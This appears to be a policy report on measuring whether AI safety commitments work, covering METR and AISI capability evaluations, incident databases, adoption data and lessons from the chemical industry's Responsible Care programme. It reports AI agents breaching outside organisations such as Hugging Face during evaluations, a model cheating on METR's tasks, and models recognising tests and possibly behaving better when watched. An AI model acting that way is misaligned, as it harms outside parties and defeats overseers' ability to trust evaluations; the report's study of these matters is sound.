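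In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures like these to argue that benchmarks and the forecasts based on them badly overstate what AI can do. He is right about the level of capability, at least for research inside OpenAI, though the comparison is imperfect because the two measures use different tasks and OpenAI estimated its own success rates. Those rates vary widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. They also doubled in seven months, so the real-world data show fast improvement too.

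For judging commitments, METR's time horizon is best used to measure how quickly the models covered by a commitment are changing. It can't show whether they have become more dangerous, because a model that is better at debugging software isn't necessarily better at causing harm.

### The AI Security Institute's cyber evaluations

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability, which is more directly linked to harm. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes a set of short hacking exercises, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. AISI calculates time horizons for them much as METR does but focuses on the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Human experts have attempted just over a third of the exercises, and the times for the rest are expert estimates.

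AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. The horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. The second estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

These exercises are also no longer hard enough to fully measure the most capable models. Only six are eight hours or longer, the longest is 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The published trend therefore understates what an attacker who used more tokens could do.

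The institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must break into or take over. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step range called The Last Ones. A later version of the model completed it in six of ten attempts.

The latest result is from a harder range called Zero Energy, in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026. AISI had not planted any route into the protected part of the network, so the models had to find one. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models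 crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Because AISI designed the test, its wrong forecast is fairly good evidence that progress was faster than experts expected.

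These scores are weaker evidence about attacks on real companies because AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automatic defences but no security staff to respond. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. AISI plans to correct the error in the next version of the range, which will make it a better test, but later scores won't be comparable with these.

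A range is therefore useful for showing that a model has passed a particular milestone, but it is a poor way to measure a rate of change. The Last Ones and Zero Energy differ in size, defences and starting position, so moving from one to the other does not represent a fixed amount of progress.

### What incident databases count

Two public databases are meant to record harm from AI. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, takes reports from the public, and its editors decide what to include. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to scan news articles and group those about the same event. It covers events that could have led to harm (hazards) as well as those that did (incidents).

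Stanford HAI's yearly *AI Index*, which uses the AI Incident Database, counted 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. A figure for 2026 would not yet be comparable, because the year isn't over and editors often add incidents months after they happen. The OECD's monitor records several hundred events a month, while the AI Incident Database averaged about 30 a month in 2025. Such a large difference between two counts of roughly the same thing suggests that the totals depend at least as much on the counting method as on the amount of harm.

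Both depend heavily on news coverage. If newspapers assign more reporters to AI, the counts can rise without any increase in harm. A striking deepfake of a politician is more likely to be included than a faulty system that quietly rejects benefit claims. Coverage can also fall when a type of harm becomes too common to be interesting, so the count may drop as the problem grows.

The total also doesn't reflect severity, since a chatbot's embarrassing answer and a death each count as one incident. A tracker could count only deaths, injuries or losses above a fixed amount. This would give a smaller but more meaningful series, though it would still miss unreported incidents. The legal reporting duties in Europe and the American states may eventually produce better data, if regulators publish the totals.

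### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

Some of the year's most serious incidents happened during companies' own tests. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The public had no detailed account until more than six weeks after the attack.

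Anthropic's case took longer to become public, with a delay of up to four months. The company disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, with the first breach in April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In another case, an AI company's agent reached the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

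These events show how arbitrary incident counts can be. The Hugging Face attack could be counted as one incident or 700, and Anthropic's disclosure as one or three. Counts also depend on which date is used. Anyone who counted the spring's incidents in June would have missed Anthropic's, and a database that files events by the date of the first news story would put them all in July. Incident records should therefore have separate dates for the event, its discovery and its disclosure. The time between discovery and disclosure would also be a useful indicator, because companies control it far more directly than they control the number of incidents.

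### Published results of outside safety tests

The natural indicator for safeguards would be the share of frontier models released each year for which an outside tester published results, but no established series tracks this. The closest count in the research on the White House commitments covers companies' own evaluations. By the end of 2024, only five of 16 signatories had published tests for severe risks that met the standard used in that research.

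Existing totals aren't enough to calculate the share of significant releases that have a published outside test. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research on more than 30 frontier systems over two years, but calculating the share would also require knowing how many systems companies released in that time. Someone would have to check each significant release for a published outside test, which they could do without secret information.

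Developers influence what testers publish, which is the harder problem. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement before the model's release, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the summary. In it, METR reported detecting more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested in the same setup, so the time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. OpenAI's right of approval evidently didn't prevent criticism, but readers can't know what else a draft contained.

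METR's 5 November report on Anthropic had more visible gaps. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it considered proprietary. METR's access also depended on company policy. An indicator that scored this report the same as a complete one would reward the redactions, so indicators should record what the tester could see, who approved the text and whether the developer removed anything.

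METR has some financial independence. *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express says METR gets most of its money from private philanthropies, although AI companies give it free computing credits. AISI is part of the British government and doesn't need the companies' money, but it relies on them to provide models before release and with the safeguards off.

Reporting standards would make evaluation results easier to compare. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions two that its staff contributed to. STREAM specifies what companies should disclose about their evaluations, so far mainly those on chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. A tracker could check each published evaluation against both standards.

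Even a complete set of results might not show whether models are becoming safer, because they increasingly recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the model showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. It performed about as well as its predecessor on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. If a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested, an unchanged score could hide worse behaviour in ordinary use.

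### Adoption and its broken series

Adoption figures measure exposure, meaning how much AI is in use. The best regular data on adoption by American companies comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they have used AI recently.

Until November 2025, the question covered AI used "in producing goods or services". The bureau changed it to cover any business function, so a bakery that used a chatbot to write advertisements could clearly answer yes. The share of firms using AI was about 10% under the old question and about 18% under the new one. Under the new question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

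Reported adoption rose from 10% to 22%, but about eight of those 12 percentage points appeared when the survey question changed. Only four are growth that the survey measured consistently. The old series can show the trend up to autumn 2025 and the new one the trend from then on, but a chart should leave a gap between them.

The survey also doesn't measure how much a firm uses AI, and use can grow quickly among existing users. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of the company's coding agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. A yes-or-no question would have shown no change. OpenAI's staff are hardly typical, but the same could happen more slowly elsewhere.

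The most quoted figure for individual use is the number of people who use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI announced 800 million in October 2025 and 900 million in February 2026. It publishes the number when it chooses, usually rounded and at a product launch or funding round, and nobody outside the company audits it. The figure also covers only one product, so it would fall if users moved to a competitor, even if total use stayed the same. It can show that use has grown very large, but OpenAI publishes it too irregularly to compare one quarter with the next.

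Federal agencies must publish lists of their uses of AI, though these omit most military and intelligence uses. GAO found in 2025 that 11 selected agencies had listed 571 uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, with generative AI uses rising from 32 to 282. Some of the growth is real, since generative tools had only recently become available. But many agencies had failed to publish lists a few years earlier, so better reporting also raises the total. Agencies may also count differently, with one listing a chatbot for all its staff as a single use and another listing each office's use separately.

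### Which indicators can show a trend

METR's doubling time and the Census series can both be used to track trends, as long as METR's tasks and the Census question stay the same. AISI's exercises could also be used this way until early 2026, when models began to complete nearly all of them. The incident counts can't show whether harm is rising, and nobody has yet compiled a data series on outside tests. The other adoption figures show the direction of change but not its speed.

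| Indicator | Source | Frequency | Independence from AI companies | Comparability over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR | Irregular, as models come out | Fairly high, but it uses free computing credits | Good for growth within one suite, poor for exact levels and across suites |
| Short hacking exercises | AISI | Irregular | High, but it depends on access to models | Good until early 2026, then limited by easy tasks |
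| Cyber ranges | AISI | Irregular | High, but it depends on access to models | Poor, because each range is different |
| AI Incident Database | Nonprofit editors, from public reports | Continuous | High, but companies may not disclose incidents | Poor, because reporting and news coverage change |
| Incidents and Hazards Monitor | OECD, from news articles | Continuous | High, but companies may not disclose incidents | Poor as a measure of harm, better for news coverage |
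| Outside safety tests | Testers and developers | With some releases | Mixed, since developers may approve or redact reports | None yet, because no series exists |
| Firms using AI | Census Bureau | Every two weeks | High | Good on either side of November 2025, not across it |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | OpenAI | When OpenAI chooses | None | Shows direction only |
| Federal uses of AI | Agencies' own lists | Yearly | High, though agencies report on themselves | Weak, because agencies count uses differently |

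## Comparing commitments with outcomes

To show that carrying out a commitment changed anything, a tracker has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. This is unusually hard for frontier AI because the models and the number of people using them can change a lot between a commitment and its deadline.

### Growth before the deadline

If capability doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t* ÷ *d*) before a deadline *t* days away. The table applies this formula to METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. A doubling time of 122 days, or about four months, is close to recent estimates, while 196 days is closer to the average since 2019.

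| Time allowed | Example of a task with this deadline | Growth if *d* = 122 | Growth if *d* = 196 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | Testing framework under Executive Order 14409 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 270 days | NIST guidelines under Executive Order 14110 | 4.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 365 days | Yearly report under the Hiroshima AI Process | 8.0 times | 3.6 times |

These figures assume a constant rate and don't describe what happened in the time before those deadlines. The choice of doubling time makes little difference over 60 days, but over a year the faster rate gives more than twice as much growth. Anyone who claims that models became eight times more capable while a company prepared its report should therefore give a range of about four to eight times.

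Yearly reports go out of date quickly at either rate. Someone who opens one at a random moment finds information that is on average six months old, even if the company compiled it instantly. In six months, time horizons grow 2.8 times at the faster rate and 1.9 times at the slower one. Yearly reporting is good enough for facts that change slowly, such as who sits on a board committee, but not for test results or safeguards on a particular model. California's SB 53 handles these better by requiring a report with each new frontier model. For companies that improve a model in many small steps, quarterly reports would limit growth from one report to the next to 1.4 to 1.7 times.

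### From incident counts to rates

The number of reported incidents depends on three quantities:

*N* = *E* × *r* × *p*

*N* is the number of reports, *E* is exposure (how much AI is in use), *r* is the true rate of incidents per unit of use, and *p* is the chance that someone reports an incident and a database records it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) breaks down incident counts in the same way, borrowing from the methods health agencies use to track diseases with incomplete data.

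If use doubles and reports rise by half, reports per use fall to 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 of their earlier level. This figure reflects both the true rate of incidents (*r*) and the share of incidents that are reported (*p*). If *p* is constant, the true rate has fallen by a quarter. If *p* has halved, the true rate has risen by half, since 0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 1.5. Report counts and usage figures alone can't show which of these happened.

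Small changes at several stages of reporting can together more than halve *p*. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, keep a record and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the incident must fit the database's definition. If 80% of incidents pass each filter, 26% reach the database (0.8⁶). If 70% pass each one, only 12% do.

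Incident counts are hard to interpret without a measure of exposure. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's totals from the AI Incident Database, which rose 56%, from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024. Between the same two years, the number of AI uses listed by the 11 federal agencies that GAO examined rose 94%. If *p* stayed constant and exposure grew as fast as these uses, the true rate fell by a fifth (1.56 / 1.94 = 0.80). If exposure instead grew as fast as the agencies' uses of generative AI, which increased almost ninefold, the rate fell by 82%.

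Neither result is believable, because the database covers many countries and kinds of AI, while the usage figures come from parts of one government. To measure exposure properly, a tracker would need a measure such as hours of use or tasks completed, for the same systems and places as the incidents.

*The Watchtower Imperative* interprets the rising counts as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can assure its safety. That may be true, but the counts are equally consistent with a falling rate. The paper is probably right that the totals are severe underestimates, but an undercount distorts the trend only if the missing share changes, and nobody knows whether it has.

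*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, makes a more careful attempt. It compares an index of AI use with an index of incidents drawn from the AI Incident Database, company disclosures and other sources, and finds that incidents have fallen relative to use. Some biases in the data would understate this decline. For instance, when OpenAI or Anthropic invests more in detecting misuse, it has more cases to disclose, including harms it prevented, which inflates the incident index. But the authors suspect that growing underreporting to the AI Incident Database heavily outweighs the extra reports that public attention brings. If they are right, some or all of the apparent decline could be a decline in reporting.

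### A check against mandatory reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to test a database built from media reports against better data. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the state's monthly collision counts with the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would mean the two series rose and fell together perfectly. Allowing for reporting delays raised it to 0.20 at best, which could easily be due to chance.

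After the company Cruise suspended its driverless operations in October 2023, its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. This drop is clear in the state's data but not in the AI Incident Database, partly because the state counts minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. The database may therefore follow serious accidents better than these figures suggest. But a safety pledge is unlikely to have a visible effect on the database if taking an entire fleet off the road did not.

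Even California's collision counts wouldn't show that Cruise's cars had become safer, because the cars' mileage had fallen to almost nothing. So the state's mileage figures matter as much as its collision reports.

Comparing companies by their incident counts has the same problem. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. OpenAI's products have a very large number of users and reporters follow the company closely, so its count would probably be high even if its products were fairly safe. According to the study, incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Many of the companies that signed safety commitments fit that description, so raw counts would tend to make signatories look worse than other companies.

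### Before and after

The simplest way to look for an effect is to compare an indicator before and after a commitment. But the difference also reflects everything else that changed over that period, which can make the commitment look more or less effective than it was. If a risk would have grown eightfold without a commitment and grows fourfold with it, the commitment has halved the risk relative to what it would have been, but the comparison shows only that the risk quadrupled.

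The bias can also make a programme look better than it is. The American Chemistry Council reports that companies in its safety programme reduced their injury and illness rates by more than 24% between 2017 and 2024. Readers would need the figures for other chemical companies to know whether the programme contributed to the reduction.

Abraham and colleagues come closest to measuring what AI commitments have achieved. They compared the risk of deepfake incidents in the three months before and after each of 22 laws, platform policies and other governance events. They adjusted the incident counts for public attention, measured by Google searches, and for the availability of deepfake tools, measured by the popularity of eight open-source projects.

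Adjusted risk rose by 0.44 standard deviations after the Bletchley Declaration and by 0.29 after the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but neither increase was statistically significant. It fell by a statistically significant 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok updated its policy in August 2020. The paper concludes that rules can work when they apply to a platform with the power to act, but that international frameworks can't reach anonymous users of software that anyone can download.

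That explanation is plausible, but the statistics are weak evidence for it. Deepfake incidents averaged about 0.2 to 0.3 a month in 2020, so the six months around the TikTok update would usually contain one or two. The results for Bletchley and the AI Act don't show that either failed, because a declaration about frontier AI research was unlikely to reduce deepfakes within three months, and most of the Act's duties started later. The paper calls its results descriptive and warns that other events may overlap with the three-month periods.

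The scores for the White House commitments can't fill this gap, because they measure disclosure rather than safety.

### Signatories and non-signatories

A comparison group helps remove trends that affect everyone. In a difference-in-differences study, researchers subtract the change among non-signatories from the change among signatories. The figures below are invented.

| Serious incidents per million hours of use | Before | After | Change |
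|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Non-signatories | 8 | 5 | −3 |

Comparing signatories before and after the pledge would suggest that it prevented four incidents per million hours. Comparing the two groups only at the end would suggest that it did harm, because signatories still have more incidents. Incidents per million hours fell by four among signatories and by three among non-signatories, so the difference in differences is −4 − (−3) = −1. The pledge therefore prevented one incident per million hours, but only if the two groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount.

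Comparing companies that signed a safety pledge with those that didn't can misstate the pledge's effect, because the two groups often would have behaved differently even without it. Companies that already planned to improve may be more willing to sign, which makes a pledge look effective when it isn't. Companies with serious problems may sign to protect their reputations, which can hide a real benefit. The comparison also understates the effect if non-signatories copy the signatories' safety tests.

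There are very few frontier AI companies to compare. For the 2026 White House Accord, the most obvious comparison would be between the six signatories and two companies whose leaders attended the meeting without signing, Microsoft and Amazon. Even the clearest possible result, in which Microsoft and Amazon did worse than all six signatories, would occur by chance one time in 28, because there are 28 ways to choose two companies out of eight.

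Researchers could compare reported incidents at companies that published a safety framework after the Seoul summit with those at companies that promised one but didn't publish it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20 signatories in the second group. Three of the eight are Chinese, so any difference between the groups might come from national law or from what English-language newspapers cover.

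A third design, staggered adoption, uses the different dates on which companies sign a pledge. Companies that haven't yet signed serve as the comparison for those that have. If each group improves soon after it signs, other explanations become less likely. The design fails if companies sign when they are about to improve anyway, or if they start changing before they sign. It can also mislead if researchers compare later signatories with early ones that are still improving, because the later signatories' progress then looks small even if the pledge helped both groups.

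Companies joined the White House commitments of 2023 in three rounds, but the first two were only about two months apart and the third added just Apple, so early and late signatories are hard to compare. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that in industries with few large firms, almost all of them usually adopt a programme at about the same time, which makes its effects hard to identify. They chose to study the chemical industry partly because many firms there stayed out.

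### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. When researchers studied the programme's first years, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

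King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members of Responsible Care reduced their pollution faster than other firms. Their data came from a federal inventory in which factories must report their toxic chemical releases, and covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, which left many non-members for comparison.

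King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. Large factories also pollute more than small ones, so for each year they predicted every facility's emissions from its size and its part of the industry, and measured how far the actual emissions were above or below the prediction. They then averaged these gaps for each firm and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

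Even after these adjustments, members were dirtier than non-members to begin with. From 1990 they also improved more slowly, by about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' yearly improvement, a modest but statistically significant difference.

King and Lenox then compared each firm with its own record, which removes permanent differences between firms. Members still appeared to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This comparison relied on firms that joined or left during those years, and few did. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that Responsible Care had slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it hadn't sped it up.

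The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a before-and-after study would have made Responsible Care look like a success. But non-members accounted for most of the acceleration in that decline after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to firms outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members counts a real benefit of the programme as evidence against it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look more polluting.

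### What later studies found

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticised this work because firms chose whether to join, which could bias the results in either direction, and because some of the data on factory output were very unreliable. They said a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

The study addressed the selection problem with what economists call an instrument, something that affects whether a firm joins Responsible Care but doesn't directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, political pressure over a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join without directly causing it to reduce pollution in Louisiana. This works only if improvements at the New Jersey plant don't also make it cheaper to clean up the Louisiana plant.

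Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used this method in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* and found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Their earlier working paper had found no reduction on average, and several versions of its analysis showed increases of 7–9% in air pollution intensity. The results changed so much between drafts that the exact figure is doubtful, but neither draft found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

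By contrast, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that Responsible Care reduced accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or 69%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated reduction was less than a quarter as large, at 0.66 per 100 plants.

The contrast may arise because accidents are sudden and public, so a firm has more to lose from one than from a gradual rise in emissions. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* gives this some support. It found that an accident at one chemical firm did less damage to the others after the industry set up its programme. One purpose of the programme was to protect the firms' shared reputation, which it could do without reducing pollution.

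When the Duke Chronicle, Duke University's student newspaper, reported King and Lenox's results in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the programme's defenders replied that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a security programme now had third-party verification. In 2005 the industry made outside certification mandatory for members, which many critics had wanted.

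Third-party certification of voluntary programs had no measurable effect on average in two studies. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible change in members' emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found the same for accidents at 1,136 facilities.

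These findings complicate King's later advice. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that effective programmes need outside pressure and impartial evaluation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. He may still be right, because a certifier can only check whether a firm meets the programme's requirements. If those requirements concern management practices, a firm can pass without polluting less. The auditors that AI companies are to hire under the 2026 Accord could have the same problem.

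### Improving the score

A company can also raise its score without reducing any risk. One Responsible Care code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't say by how much. King and Lenox point out that a firm could meet it by using less paper in its offices. They warn that a common standard makes firms look alike, so outsiders have more trouble identifying the bad ones.

There is more evidence that AI companies could chase scores than that they deliberately do so. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House commitments. Twelve, including last-placed Apple, earned the point for advancing safety research, but only five earned the point for safety evaluations. A company that wanted another point with little effort would publish a safety paper before it tested a model for severe risks.

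Companies can also game measures that score text. *Whose Risks Count?* treats an incident as covered if the company had disclosed that type of risk to investors, whether or not it described anything like the incident. This is a sensible way to compare thousands of pages, and the paper acknowledges that a stricter match would find less coverage. But if companies knew that investors used such a measure, they could score well by listing every risk in general terms.

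A company can also change the policy that others will score. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to safety frameworks, records that Anthropic removed a commitment on deleting model weights. Anthropic announced that it was dropping hard unilateral commitments as a class but didn't mention this one, and the researchers eventually counted the change as announced. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the removal, but a tracker that scored only the current policy would miss it.

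Random checks would make false or empty claims riskier. Suppose a company claims to satisfy all 30 indicators in a rubric, but six of the claims are false. An auditor who picks five indicators at random and examines the internal evidence has about a 70% chance of finding at least one false claim. The auditor needs access to that evidence but doesn't have to examine all 30 claims, and the company can't know in advance which ones the auditor will check.

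A tracker can also change some of its questions each year and publish the new ones only after scoring. Companies would then find it harder to write documents to fit the rubric, but scores would be less comparable over time. Keeping half of the questions fixed would still allow some comparison across years. If a company's score rose only on the fixed half, the tracker would have reason to check whether the company had written its documents to fit those questions.

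A tracker that rewards low incident counts gives companies a reason to hide incidents. It could instead score companies on how quickly they disclose incidents and how often they do so before a journalist or victim does, so that they get credit for honesty even when their number of incidents goes up.

Finally, researchers should choose the outcome before they see the results. Responsible Care looks like a failure if the outcome is pollution and a success if it is accidents, so anyone who chooses afterwards could support either conclusion. For the Accord, researchers could publish their chosen outcome and the companies they will compare before the first milestones fall due.
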